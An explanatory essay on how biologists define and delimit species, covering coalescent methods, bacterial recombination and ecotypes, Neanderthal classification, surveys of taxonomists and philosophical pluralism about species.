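Cheap DNA sequencing gave taxonomists hope that a statistical method could determine the boundaries between species. Many now use the multispecies coalescent, which *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies* (Jiao, Flouri and Yang, 2021) describes as extending an earlier single-population model to several species.

Two lizards' copies of the same gene can be traced back from offspring to parent until the lines meet, or coalesce, in a single ancestral copy. If the lizards come from one freely mating population, the lines can meet at any time in the past, and they tend to meet sooner in a small population because it has fewer possible ancestors. If the lizards come from populations that have exchanged no genes since they separated, the lines can meet only before the separation. One gene is weak evidence because chance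 largely determines when its lines meet, but a shortage of recent meetings across hundreds of genes is evidence of a split. The program bpp compares how well a one-species model and a two-species model account for the DNA and reports the probability of each.

The "species" in this model are populations that mate at random within themselves and exchange no genes with each other. *Embracing heterogeneity* warns that they may be only populations by other standards, because the model requires only that they have stopped exchanging genes, even briefly. Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, say that the model should be called the "Multipopulation Coalescent". They tested it by simulating a history in which populations kept splitting but only some became species. When they analysed the simulated DNA with bpp, the program sometimes identified the populations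 instead of the species.

Leaché, Zhu and colleagues (2018) object in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* that no method could have passed this test, because the simulation turned a population into a species at a random moment and the change left no mark on its DNA. They add that hardly any real species forms in one generation, and that no taxonomist would recognise a species ten generations old. Both objections seem right, but they don't show that the method works. If a population can become a species without leaving a trace in the stretches of DNA that biologists compare, those stretches alone cannot show which populations are species.

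Leaché and colleagues confirmed that the method splits too much. They simulated two populations that exchanged ten migrants in each direction each generation, enough, they thought, to make the populations one species under any definition. When they took one gene copy from each population, the two copies shared an ancestor more recent than the original split at 62.75 per cent of sampled genome locations. The figure for a single population would have been 63.21 per cent. That difference of less than half a percentage point is enough for the method to select the two-species model once the data cover enough locations, and collecting more DNA only strengthens the support for this wrong answer. The model fits the difference by inferring a split about one-thirtieth as old as the real one.

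The same thing happens with real animals. *Species Delimitation Using Genomic Data* reports heavy over-splitting, relative to current classifications, in all four groups of species it examines. In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, coalescent programs strongly supported dividing giraffes into three species, and also into five. Only two of the five had any fixed mutation of their own in the 21 stretches of nuclear DNA compared, so a taxonomist who required such a mutation would reject the other three.

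One remedy is to use the model to estimate how far two populations have diverged and to decide separately how much divergence makes a species. Jackson and colleagues had proposed a genealogical divergence index for this purpose in 2017. In its simplest form it is

gdi = 1 − e^(−2τ/θ)

where τ is the time since the split and θ is a measure of population size, both in units of expected mutations. The index is the probability that two gene copies from the same population meet more recently than the split. It starts at 0 when populations separate and approaches 1 as they stay apart. Jackson and colleagues suggested treating two populations as one species below 0.2 and as two above 0.7, with no verdict in between. The shallow split that the model inferred for Leaché's simulated populations would score below 0.1, so a taxonomist who used the index would correctly merge them.

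But the index measures time relative to population size. If the populations have been apart for T generations and N animals breed in each, 2τ/θ equals T/2N. Populations of 1,000 breeding animals reach 0.7 after about 2,400 generations, while populations of a million take about 2.4 million. Two small island populations could therefore count as species while two large mainland populations that separated earlier do not. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.7 are also conventions, like any threshold for gene flow.

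Later methods use more information. Kornai, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration*, combine the index with a model that allows for migration, and apply it to giraffes, milksnakes and sunfish. *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation* describes a model of speciation that separates populations from species fairly well under many realistic conditions. Biologists must already know the status of some of the populations to use it, and coalescent methods are unreliable on genetic data alone, according to the paper. Sukumaran and Knowles had similarly advised taxonomists to look at the animals' bodies, ecology and behaviour as well, as The Molecular Ecologist reported in *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017).

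### Species as occupants of a niche

In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed an ecological species concept. It defines a species as a lineage, or a set of closely related lineages, that occupies an adaptive zone at least slightly different from that of any other lineage in its range, and that evolves separately from lineages outside its range. An adaptive zone is roughly a niche, meaning the food, ground, climate, enemies and competitors to which a way of life is suited. Under this concept, natural selection keeps a species together by removing individuals that do badly in its niche.

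Van Valen's main example was North American oaks. The swamp white oak grows mostly on low, wet ground. The bur oak also grows on dry slopes and at the edge of the prairie, where its thick bark protects it from fire. The two cross where they meet, and Van Valen thought bur oaks in Quebec probably exchange many more genes with nearby swamp white oaks than with bur oaks in Texas. Grouping trees strictly by how many genes they exchange would therefore put the Quebec bur oaks with the swamp white oaks. Yet the bur oaks of Quebec and Texas are recognisably the same kind of tree. Van Valen's explanation is that the same way of life selects for the same features in both places, while seedlings with an unsuitable mixture of genes tend to die.

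This explains well why the oaks stay distinct, but the oaks are a weak test of the definition, because Mayr's revised account and Mallet's also treat them as two species on the grounds that they have not fused. The accounts differ more clearly when two lineages share a niche. If two populations of beetle lived on the same trees in the same way but could not interbreed, Mayr would count them as two species, while Van Valen could count them as one.

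There is no settled way to count niches, either. The lizards on the three hills eat the same insects and hide in the same sort of crack, which suggests one niche. But a brown lizard on black rock soon dies, which suggests three. A biologist can describe any population's way of life finely enough to make it unique or broadly enough to include its neighbours. Gutiérrez and Garbino regard ecological roles as harder to demonstrate objectively than shared ancestry or fixed differences, and the lizards illustrate why. Still, one clear advantage of Van Valen's definition over Mayr's is that it applies to organisms that never mate.

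### Bacteria that exchange genes

Many bacteria take in DNA from other cells. In homologous recombination, a stretch of incoming DNA replaces a similar stretch of the cell's own. In lateral gene transfer, a cell acquires DNA from a more distant relative, often including genes it lacked. Both processes complicate the family tree, but recombination within a group also makes its members more alike, much as sex does in animals.

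In 1991 Daniel Dykhuizen and Louis Green used this likeness to adapt Mayr's concept to bacteria. If a microbiologist draws a separate family tree for each gene in a set of strains, and the strains recombine, the trees will conflict, because a cell may have got one gene from its parent and another from a neighbour. If two groups do not recombine with each other, every tree will show the same division between them. Under this recombination concept, gene trees conflict within a species but agree on the divisions between species.

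The biological species concept fits many bacteria. In *Do "asexual" bacteria form biological species?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024), Coyne describes a study that found the expected signs of recombination in 54 of 91 named species. Another named species contained two clusters with little or no recombination between them, so applying the concept confirmed much of the list and also corrected it. These results are fairly strong evidence that reproductive isolation has something to do with clusters of bacteria, which Coyne had earlier doubted.

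But bacteria vary enormously in how much they recombine. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva (2009), in *On the origin of prokaryotic species*, describe *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, as probably the most active recombiner known. In *Staphylococcus aureus*, mutation outpaces recombination by about ten to one. Barriers between bacteria are also less definite than those between animals, because cells exchange DNA less easily as their sequences diverge, and different genes diverge at different speeds. Two populations may therefore still recombine in one part of the genome long after they have stopped in another. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva cite an estimate that different regions of the chromosomes of *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella enterica* separated at different times over about 70 million years.

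Frederick Cohan, a microbiologist at Wesleyan University, divides bacteria into ecotypes, populations that each have their own niche. For example, a flask might contain two foods, one that only alpha cells can use and another that only beta cells can use. If a mutation makes one alpha cell slightly better at using its food, its descendants gradually replace all the other alphas. Because each cell passes on its whole genome, this also removes most of the other genetic differences among the alphas. The betas are unaffected because the new alphas cannot eat their food. Repeated replacements of this kind keep each ecotype genetically uniform while the two diverge. Cohan thinks that ecotypes are the closest bacterial equivalent of animal species and that most named species of bacteria are more like genera.

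Recombination can disrupt the process, because a winning mutation that passes into other alphas can spread without the rest of the genome in which it arose, so the other differences survive. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva also cite an experiment in which a single clone of *E. coli*, living on one food, diversified into more than five types within 26 days, although there did not seem to be a niche for each. Cohan Lab's *Recombination Does Not Hinder Prokaryotic Speciation* (2015) gives evidence on the other side from *Synechococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Two major lineages, which prefer very different temperatures, recombined much more within themselves than with each other, as the recombination concept predicts. Within each lineage, though, Cohan's group found many populations specialised for particular temperatures and depths, even though recombination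 continued there. The springs would therefore hold two species if species were defined by recombination, but many more if they were defined by ecology.

Working microbiologists mostly use a simpler criterion. They line up the genes that two genomes share and calculate the percentage of DNA letters that match, known as average nucleotide identity. If the figure is above about 95 per cent, they normally call the bacteria one species. *Sequence‐discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes* (Konstantinidis, 2023) traces this number to a laboratory test of how well DNA from two strains binds together, which had an accepted cut-off of 70 per cent. Across about 90,000 genomes, members of roughly 97 per cent of named species match one another at more than 95 per cent of letters and match other species at less than 86 per cent.

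That agreement is partly built in, since microbiologists chose the original cut-off to reproduce species they had already named. The gap in the data is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in surveys of all the DNA in a sample of seawater, which don't depend on anyone's choice of strains. But its position varies between species. Two of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean have members that match at only 92 or 93 per cent, while some young species seem to need a threshold nearer 98. A smaller gap, at about 99.5 per cent, appears within most species. The standard is also far broader than the one for animals. Under the old binding test, according to Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva, a single bacterial species can be as diverse as a whole order of vertebrates, such as the primates.

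The threshold is a delimitation criterion, and explaining the gap requires a species concept. Konstantinidis suspects that recombination causes the gap, because in one experiment DNA that matched at about 94 per cent was one-fifth as likely to recombine as identical DNA, and at about 90 per cent recombination almost stopped. In 2023 he called the evidence that recombination holds species together anecdotal. He and his co-workers have since studied two species closely. In *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness*, Conrad, Brink and colleagues (2024) found that recombination often removed three to five times as many differences as mutation created over the same period in the salt-loving *Salinibacter ruber*. Closely related cells also rose and fell in number together, as they would if they shared a niche. They conclude that ecology and recombination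 work together, both in this species and in *E. coli*. Where they do, the two concepts will often agree.

Even then, the agreement may cover only part of the genome. An early comparison of three strains of *E. coli* found 7,638 genes in at least one strain but only 2,998, or 39 per cent, in all three. By contrast, *Prokaryotic evolution and the tree of life are two different things* (Bapteste, O'Malley and colleagues, 2009) observes that three animals or plants of one species have nearly the same set of genes. Lateral transfer accounts for much of the difference. A harmless strain can become dangerous by acquiring genes from elsewhere, and the acquired stretch may go on recombining with the population it came from. Part of the cell's genome then belongs with its neighbours and part with a different group, so the recombination concept, applied gene by gene, would put the same cell in two species.

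### The *Thermotoga* study

*Thermotoga* is a genus of bacteria that thrive near the boiling point of water, in places such as hot springs and oil reservoirs. In *Recombination in Thermotoga* (2006), Nesbø, Dlutek and Doolittle compared genome regions in four lineages from widely separated parts of the world. The lineages live in distinct environments and differ in their physiology and in 3 to 20 per cent of their genes. Even the closest two match at no more than 96 per cent of the DNA letters in the genes they share. Nesbø and colleagues write that, by most definitions then in use, these were different ecotypes and different species.

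They nevertheless found compelling evidence that the lineages had recombined with each other. A microbiologist who defines species by recombination would therefore put them all in one species, while one who follows Cohan would recognise several. Bapteste and colleagues interpret the case the same way. The similarity threshold does not settle the question. At 95 per cent, the closest lineages might count as one species. Some microbiologists have proposed 99 per cent, to match the diversity of animal species, and at that threshold all four would be separate.

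The choice of species concept affects a long-running debate among microbiologists over whether bacterial species live all over the world or only in particular regions. *Thermotoga* is one widespread species if recombination defines species, but if each ecotype is a species, each may be local, even though the cells are in the same places either way. Nesbø and colleagues conclude that no single concept can accommodate bacteria whose ecological divisions don't match their patterns of gene exchange, and that without a single concept the question about worldwide species makes little sense.

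A larger study makes the contrast less sharp. *Evidence for extensive gene flow and Thermotoga subpopulations in subsurface and marine environments* (Nesbø, Swithers and colleagues, 2015) compares 11 genomes from oil reservoirs under the North Sea and Japan and from marine sites as far apart as Italy and the Kuril Islands. Genes had moved among all the locations, but bacteria from the same type of environment had exchanged more with each other than with geographically closer bacteria from a different type, so the niche affects which bacteria exchange genes. A microbiologist could use recombination alone to divide these bacteria into several species by requiring a higher rate of exchange, but would have to choose the rate, as a taxonomist does with the Siberian warblers.

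## How often the definitions disagree

Specialists disagree about whether Neanderthals were the same species as us, even though they accept nearly all the same evidence. This question interests many more people than the number of *Thermotoga* species does.

### Neanderthals and modern humans

The Neanderthal and modern human lineages separated about 600,000 years ago, according to *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation* (Platt and Tishkoff, 2026). Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, while modern humans evolved in Africa. The two groups interbred in at least two periods. About 250,000 years ago, early modern humans passed some genes to Neanderthals. Around 45,000 years ago, not long before they disappeared, Neanderthals passed genes to people who had recently left Africa. Everyone whose ancestors lived outside Africa at that time still gets about 2 per cent of their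 genome from Neanderthals, so at least some of the hybrids must have had children.

Neanderthals and modern humans may not have interbred in every region they shared. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 27 Neanderthals found in Belgium and France. They found no evidence of recent modern human ancestors, although modern humans were in the region from about 47,000 years ago, when Neanderthals still lived there. But the children of mixed couples may have grown up among modern humans, in which case their genes would not appear in Neanderthal bones.

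It is harder to establish whether the hybrids were as fertile as their parents. The main evidence that they were not comes from the X chromosome. When two mammal populations begin to lose the ability to interbreed, male hybrids tend to become sterile first, because a male has no second X chromosome to make up for a gene that works badly with the rest of his genome. Natural selection then removes the foreign X chromosomes. People today have almost no Neanderthal DNA on their X chromosomes, which led Sriram Sankararaman and his co-workers to suggest in 2014 that hybrid males had been less fertile.

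Platt, Harris and Tishkoff (2026), in *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased*, tested this explanation on the earlier period of interbreeding, 250,000 years ago. If each group's X chromosomes had worked badly in the other, Neanderthals should have lost the X chromosomes they acquired from modern humans. Instead, Neanderthals had 62 per cent more modern human ancestry on the X than on their other chromosomes. They conclude that most couples were a Neanderthal man and a modern human woman. A man passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, so such couples bring relatively few Neanderthal X chromosomes into a modern human group and relatively many modern human ones into a Neanderthal group. However, one round of such matings would produce an excess of only a third, so the preference would presumably have had to persist among the couples' descendants.

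The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Matrilineal networks may be the key to understanding Neanderthal mixture*, calls this the strongest genetic test yet showing that the two groups were one biological species, though he would not have expected the same mating bias in two periods 200,000 years apart. Hybrids may still have had some difficulties. Platt and Tishkoff think that a few regions on the other chromosomes lost their Neanderthal DNA because it did not work with modern human genes. According to *Archaic introgression and the distribution of shared variation under stabilizing selection*, some of these gaps could also arise even if selection favoured exactly the same traits in both groups. *A maternal-fetal PIEZO1 incompatibility as a barrier to Neanderthal-modern human admixture* proposes that some hybrid women lost pregnancies because a variant of one gene reduced the oxygen reaching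 the fetus. The case for a large drop in fertility has become much weaker, but a small drop remains possible.

Neanderthal and modern human skeletons are easy to tell apart. In *Are Neanderthals same species as us*, Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London explains that Neanderthals had longer, lower skulls and wider pelvises. Even the three tiny bones of the middle ear differ more, on average, between Neanderthals and modern humans than between chimpanzees and gorillas.

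Most of the Neanderthal genome fits a tree in which Neanderthals and modern humans separated 600,000 years ago. But Hawks says that every Neanderthal after the first period of interbreeding got about 6 per cent of its genome from African ancestors, and that African mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes had completely replaced the Neanderthals' own. A tree drawn from mitochondrial DNA alone would therefore make the two groups look much more closely related.

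The ecological definition gives the least certain answer. Sarah Tishkoff told Penn Today that the Neanderthals' ancestors had adapted to life in Eurasia while ours evolved in Africa, which suggests two niches. But modern humans later moved into the same regions. Jerry Coyne's post *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (2026), on Why Evolution Is True, lists competition between the groups as one possible reason Neanderthals disappeared, and the two groups would have competed most if they lived in similar ways.

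| Definition | Were they one species? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes, unless species may exchange some genes | Fertile hybrids in at least two periods |
| Phylogenetic, diagnosability version | No | Differences in skull, pelvis and ear bones |
| Phylogenetic, monophyly version | No by the main tree; yes if any mixing disqualifies a branch | An old split, but each group has ancestors in the other |
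| Ecological | Unclear | Separate homelands, then shared regions |

The "unless" in the first row matters because, under both Mayr's later account and Mallet's, the answer depends on whether populations fuse when they meet. Coyne describes a mathematical model in which repeated waves of modern humans, from a population ten to a hundred times larger, absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding. He acknowledges that the model shows only what was possible. If the Neanderthals were absorbed this way, the populations fused and were one species. If they died out from cold or competition instead, nobody knows whether they would have stayed distinct.

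Specialists can also reach the same verdict from different definitions. In the same post, Coyne presented the evolutionary biologist David Hillis as a fellow supporter of the biological concept who also counts Neanderthals as *Homo sapiens*. Hillis replied in the comments that this was not entirely accurate. He thinks of species as lineages that evolve independently, and he counts Neanderthals as *Homo sapiens* because their lineage merged with ours. The two argued about definitions for several more rounds, until Hillis remarked that in practice they recognised the same species, at least among organisms that reproduce sexually.

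Stringer accepts that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* interbred and concludes that the biological species concept is at fault. He points out that wolves, bears, baboons and big cats also hybridise with related species, as do at least 16 per cent of bird species by one estimate. In his view, groups that stayed apart long enough to evolve such different skeletons can be separate species whether they interbred or not. *Were Neanderthals and Homo sapiens 'good species'?* also argues against using evidence of interbreeding to merge the two.

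Hillis also argues that people would think it racist to call a living Neanderthal non-human. They probably would, but this is a reason to treat Neanderthals as people and does not settle how to classify them. Stringer puts them in another species and still calls them human.

### Counting species under two definitions

In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (2004), Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues set out to estimate how often definitions of species disagree. They searched the literature for groups of organisms that taxonomists had classified under both a phylogenetic concept and another concept. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48 per cent more species than the others, and those species had smaller populations and ranges.

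These groups were not a random sample. Taxonomists have more reason to reclassify a group whose existing species look too broad, so published reclassifications probably exaggerate the difference. Where the phylogenetic classification came later, it may also have used newer evidence, so some of the extra species may be due to better data rather than the definition.

In *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016) avoided the first problem by drawing 200 species at random from a standard list of 9,159 bird species. Three of them divided the sample and examined museum specimens from across each species' range. They looked for populations with a distinct plumage pattern, colour or shape, and ignored slight differences in size or shade. A distinct population counted as a phylogenetic species if it lived apart from the others or met them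 only in a narrow zone. The 200 species contained an average of 1.97 phylogenetic species each. At that rate the world would have 18,043 bird species (95 per cent confidence interval 15,845 to 20,470), about twice as many as on the list.

For 59 per cent of the sample, the ornithologists found only one phylogenetic species each, so the two definitions agreed. The doubling came from the other 41 per cent, which contained up to eleven each. The method also treated different-looking birds that lived in the same place as one variable species, so the definitions could disagree about birds from different islands or mountain ranges but hardly ever about birds from the same place.

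The total also depends on who does the counting. The three ornithologists' averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48. The lowest would give about 15,200 species if applied to the whole list, and the highest, Cracraft's, would give about 22,700. Barrowclough and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three sets of results and concluded that ornithologists would apply the definition fairly consistently. But each ornithologist examined only about 67 species, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

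They also reviewed published studies of mitochondrial DNA from 437 bird species and found an average of 2.4 separate branches per species. This average is probably too high for birds in general because, as they acknowledge, geneticists tend to study species they already suspect of varying from place to place. Taxonomists had changed the list much less than either figure would require. After about 25 years of revisions, the 200 species in the random sample had become 218.

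### Which definitions biologists hold

Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević (2017), in *What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?*, surveyed 193 biologists at universities in the United States and the European Union, not all of whom answered every question. When asked which concept they used most often in their research, 32 per cent chose the biological concept, 17 per cent chose a phylogenetic one and 12 per cent said they used none. Eighty per cent thought that no single concept applies to all branches of biology, and only a third thought having one would be desirable. Of the 172 who answered a question about whether species are real, 70 said that they are real entities, while 99 preferred to call them useful concepts or mere labels.

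The sample is rough. Pušić and colleagues first approached 20 randomly chosen universities and had seven completed questionnaires after three weeks. They then asked heads of biology departments to take the survey and forward it to people they knew. The respondents included cell biologists, physiologists and neurobiologists, who seldom have to decide where one species ends and another begins.

In *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, Stankowski and Ravinet (2021) surveyed researchers and found that two randomly chosen respondents would most likely disagree about the nature of species. Experience made no difference, but researchers were less likely to disagree if they had similar training and studied the same organism. This may be because people learn a definition during their training, or because they choose one that suits the organisms they study. Stankowski and Ravinet do not regard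 the variety of definitions as a problem.

Two biologists who disagree about what a species is may still agree that a particular frog belongs to a new species. Coyne and Hillis, for example, agreed about Neanderthals. Surveys of opinion cannot show how often such agreement happens.

### An experiment with three invented species

Many biologists assume that taxonomists who prefer the biological concept tend to lump populations together and that those who prefer the diagnosability version of the phylogenetic concept tend to split them. Conix, Cuypers and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa*, tested this with an experiment. They invented a plant, a frog and a flatworm, so that nobody would already have an opinion about them, and wrote a short abstract announcing each as a new species. They designed all three as grey-area cases, in which competent taxonomists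 could reasonably disagree.

Each abstract had several versions that were as alike as possible except in one respect:

- The plant was threatened, abundant or of unstated status. This tested whether taxonomists are readier to recognise a species that needs protection.
- The frog differed from its relatives in a few features of its anatomy. Other versions added more anatomy, mitochondrial DNA or ecological evidence.
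- The flatworm exchanged genes with its relatives or did not, or the abstract left gene flow out. This tested the influence of the biological concept.

Each taxonomist read one randomly chosen version of each abstract and said whether they agreed that the organism was a new species. They said which species concept they preferred only afterwards. Conix and colleagues removed hurried responses, responses with no verdicts and responses from people who were not taxonomists, which left 447 responses.

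On average, 28 per cent of the taxonomists who read a given version disagreed with the majority. The minority was smallest for the plant, at 18 per cent in one version, and largest for the frog with the least evidence, at 46 per cent. Conix and his co-authors had expected more disagreement. Before collecting the data, they defined strong disagreement as a minority that very probably exceeded 25 per cent, and only four of the ten versions met that standard.

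With limited anatomical evidence, 46 per cent accepted the frog as a new species. The figure rose to 61 per cent with more anatomical evidence, 73 per cent with ecological evidence and 82 per cent with mitochondrial DNA.

The taxonomists' preferred concept had almost no effect on their judgements. It should have mattered most for the flatworm, since a supporter of the biological concept has reason to accept the worm if it exchanges no genes with its relatives and reject it otherwise. Yet in the statistical model, an estimated 63 per cent of these supporters would accept the worm even with gene flow, and gene flow mattered about as much to everyone else. Taxonomists who shared a concept disagreed about as often as those who did not.

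Whether the plant was threatened also didn't matter in the planned test. But when Conix and his co-authors added later responses, taxonomists in poorer countries seemed more willing to accept the plant if it was threatened.

They conclude that much of the disagreement over grey-area cases is practical, with taxonomists differing more over how much evidence is enough than over what a species is. If rival concepts were the main cause, taxonomists who shared a concept should have agreed with each other much more often, but they did not.

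A change of definition did double the number of species in the recount of the world's birds, but the ornithologists applied their definition strictly, using explicit rules to decide each case, whereas the taxonomists in the experiment only named the concept they preferred. The biological concept does not specify how much gene flow is too much, so two of its supporters can read about the same worm and disagree. Supporters of every concept can also find mitochondrial DNA convincing, because they can take it as a sign of isolation, separate ancestry or a diagnosable difference. Rival definitions produce different lists of species when people apply them strictly, but most taxonomists do not seem to work that way.

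A preferred concept could still influence what evidence working taxonomists choose to collect. The experiment did not test this, because everyone who read the same version had the same evidence. Someone who thinks species are the smallest diagnosable groups has more reason to search for small, fixed differences, and will probably find more of them.

The flatworm was also a weak test because gene flow changed few people's minds, whatever their concept. The worm was accepted by 66 per cent when it exchanged genes with its relatives and by 76 per cent when it did not. When the overall effect is this small, a modest difference between supporters of different concepts would be hard to detect.

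Conix and colleagues describe other limits of their study. They recruited through mailing lists and personal networks, and 44 per cent of the respondents were European. Taxonomists rarely judge a species from 150 words or outside the group they specialise in, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing information. The plant may not have been a real grey-area case, since about four in five taxonomists rejected it. They designed the analysis of species concepts after seeing the data, and they recommend treating it as a basis for further research.

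### Official lists

Conservationists have to settle such cases because they need a list of the species they are trying to protect. The best-known list is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which rates species by their risk of extinction. CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered wildlife, uses its own lists. Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, asked the expert groups that assess species for the Red List where their classifications came from. Of the 82 groups whose organisms CITES also covers, 68 did not use the CITES lists.

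Garnett and his co-authors compared the sources of the lists, and two sources can name the same species, as they do for marine turtles, so this does not mean that 68 groups disagree with CITES about which species exist. Some of the real differences come from delay. CITES takes three to ten years to review a change. Its member countries must then approve it, and any of them may have political reasons to object. They have debated for many years whether Africa has one species of elephant or two, and still do not fully agree.

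Only a few of the expert groups said they used a particular species concept. BirdLife International, which assesses all birds for the Red List, follows the biological concept. Two groups have deliberately adopted the diagnosability version of the phylogenetic concept. No group responsible for plants or invertebrates mentioned any dispute about taxonomy.

The groups differ more in who decides and how much evidence they require. In 14 of them, one person makes every taxonomic decision. Some groups accept a proposed species early because they fear it will go extinct while they wait for confirmation. Others demand stronger evidence to avoid spending scarce money on species that may turn out to be invalid. These groups disagree about evidence and risk, much as the taxonomists in the experiment did about the frog.

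Ornithologists have brought their lists of the world's birds closer together without first agreeing on a definition of species. A decade ago there were four competing lists. According to Garnett and colleagues, even the lists that followed the biological concept varied substantially in the number of species they recognised, though none had more than the list based on a phylogenetic concept. BirdLife International, the International Ornithological Community and the compilers of the eBird/Clements list have since merged their lists into one, called AviList. Conix and colleagues, writing while this work was under way, reported that the compilers were settling their differences by vote. The maintainers of the list that CITES uses chose not to join, so there are now two lists.

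The IUCN had long treated giraffes as one species, but in 2025 it recognised four. Coyne rejects the split in *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens* (2026), another post on Why Evolution Is True. He argues that nobody can rationally use DNA alone to divide populations that live in different places into species, and he notes that giraffes from different populations have fertile young in zoos. He concludes that there is probably only one species. But by his own account, fertile hybrids in zoos prove little, so the biological concept leaves the number of giraffe species undecided.

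In a comment on Coyne's post, a reader who classifies orchids suggested a way to test whether two populations that now live apart are separate species under the biological concept. The populations may have lived in the same place when the climate was wetter or drier. If their DNA had already diverged long before then, they probably lived side by side without merging, which would make them separate species. Biologists could apply this test to giraffes by comparing the age of the genetic differences with the age of the deserts and forests that now separate the populations.

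## Whether there is one right definition, several or none

Ornithologists can adopt a common list of birds by voting, but a vote cannot show that a definition of species is correct. Species monism is the view that only one definition is correct, whether or not biologists have found it. Species pluralism is the view that several are correct. Eliminativists think that biologists should stop treating "species" as the name of a real category.

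### The argument for pluralism

Most philosophers who defend pluralism rely on an argument like this one:

1. Several processes, including interbreeding and natural selection, divide living things into lineages.
2. These lineages cut across one another, so two populations can share a lineage of one kind but not of another.
3. Each way of grouping organisms helps to explain things that the others do not.
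4. If several groupings each explain something that the others do not, no single definition of species is the right one.

Hardly anyone disputes that interbreeding and selection both affect which populations stay distinct. Pluralists usually add common ancestry, though their argument works without it. Ancestry fits less well because it is a record of what happened to a population rather than something that acts on it now.

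Bacteria such as *Thermotoga* are good evidence that lineages cut across one another. Barker (2022), in *We Are Nearly Ready to Begin the Species Problem*, takes two more examples from older studies. Balsam poplars and cottonwoods exchange a significant number of genes, yet they have few traits in common and face different selection pressures. Californian populations of the butterfly *Euphydryas editha* exchange very few genes, yet they look alike and seem to face similar pressures. A biologist who classifies organisms by gene exchange would group the trees together and separate the butterflies, while one who classifies them by selection would do the reverse.

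Van Valen's oaks show how each grouping can explain something different. A shared way of life explains why bur oaks in Quebec and Texas both have thick bark, while crossing probably explains why a bur oak in Quebec has a gene common in the swamp white oaks next to it.

A monist can accept that biologists need several ways of grouping organisms and still hold that only one kind of group should be called a species. A botanist, for example, can report that certain trees interbreed without calling them a species. Pluralists need a further argument to show that more than one kind of group deserves the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Michael Ghiselin defended this monist view in 1987, and supporters of the biological species concept often do too. They reserve the word for interbreeding lineages because they think these have mattered most in evolution.

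Under the biological concept, most organisms on Earth would belong to no species, because most reproduce asexually. The concept does better among plants than its critics used to suppose. Barker cites a finding that 75 per cent of the clusters botanists recognise by appearance are also reproductively independent lineages. But the concept still excludes the other quarter, along with all organisms that never mate. Mayr accepted that consequence, but a monist who wants every organism to belong to a species needs a different definition.

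In 1994, Alexander Rosenberg gave a different argument for pluralism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the living world is too complex for human minds, so biologists should accept several simplified and inaccurate classifications. A biologist who knew about every birth, mating and death in the history of life would not need simplifications, so Rosenberg's reason for having several definitions would no longer apply. The argument from different processes would still apply, because the poplars and cottonwoods would still be one group by gene exchange and two by selection.

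The difference affects what counts as evidence for pluralism. When taxonomists disagreed about the invented frog, they mostly seemed to differ over how much evidence is enough. That kind of disagreement might end if they knew more, so it is weak evidence that the world itself contains several kinds of species. *Thermotoga* is much stronger evidence, because the definitions conflict there even when biologists agree on the facts.

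### Four kinds of pluralist

Philip Kitcher defended pluralism in 1984 by distinguishing two ways of explaining an organism's traits. A biologist can explain a panda's thumb by the genes and development that produce it in each panda, or by the selection that favoured it in the panda's ancestors. Kitcher thought each kind of explanation needs its own definitions of species. He defined species as lineages for explanations by ancestry and selection, and as sets of organisms with similar genes, chromosomes or development for explanations by structure. Organisms in such a set need not be related, so it could in principle include a creature on another planet.

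David Hull had argued in 1978 that this is impossible. Copper can occur anywhere in the universe, but natural selection can make a trait common in a species only if parents pass the trait on, so the species' generations have to be physically connected. Hull concluded that a species, like an animal, is a single thing spread out over space and time, and that organisms are its parts. On this view, an animal on another planet that was exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, just as a boy who happens to look like someone's son is not part of the family.

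Elliott Sober's *Sets, species, and evolution* (1984) similarly objected that an active research programme relies on the genealogical idea of species, but none relies on the structural one. Kitcher (1984) replied that all of Sober's objections failed, and continued to defend what he called pluralistic realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with the critics, pointing out that males and tree-nesting animals are groups whose members share important similarities, but taxonomists do not call either group a species.

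Those examples are a little unfair to Kitcher, since nobody has proposed males as a species. A better example for him is that microbiologists group bacteria into one species when more than 95 per cent of their DNA letters match. But most who use this rule seem to treat matching DNA as a sign of something else, such as recombination or a shared niche. If so, the critics are right about what these microbiologists think a species is.

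John Dupré accepts all of Kitcher's definitions and adds some from outside biology, such as a cook's classification of animals by taste. He calls his general view promiscuous realism and applies it to much more than species. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), a critical discussion of Dupré's book, Robert Wilson notes that Dupré's main argument for the view still draws on debates about species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that cooks' classifications have no bearing on what "species" means in biology, just as "How was work today?" has no bearing on what physicists mean by "work". That seems right about the biologists' term, but it leaves open what "species" means when a cook uses it.

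Marc Ereshefsky is stricter than Kitcher because he agrees with Hull that every species must be a lineage. But he thinks interbreeding, selection and ancestry produce different kinds of lineage. He regards particular species, such as *Homo sapiens*, as real and doubts only the general category "species".

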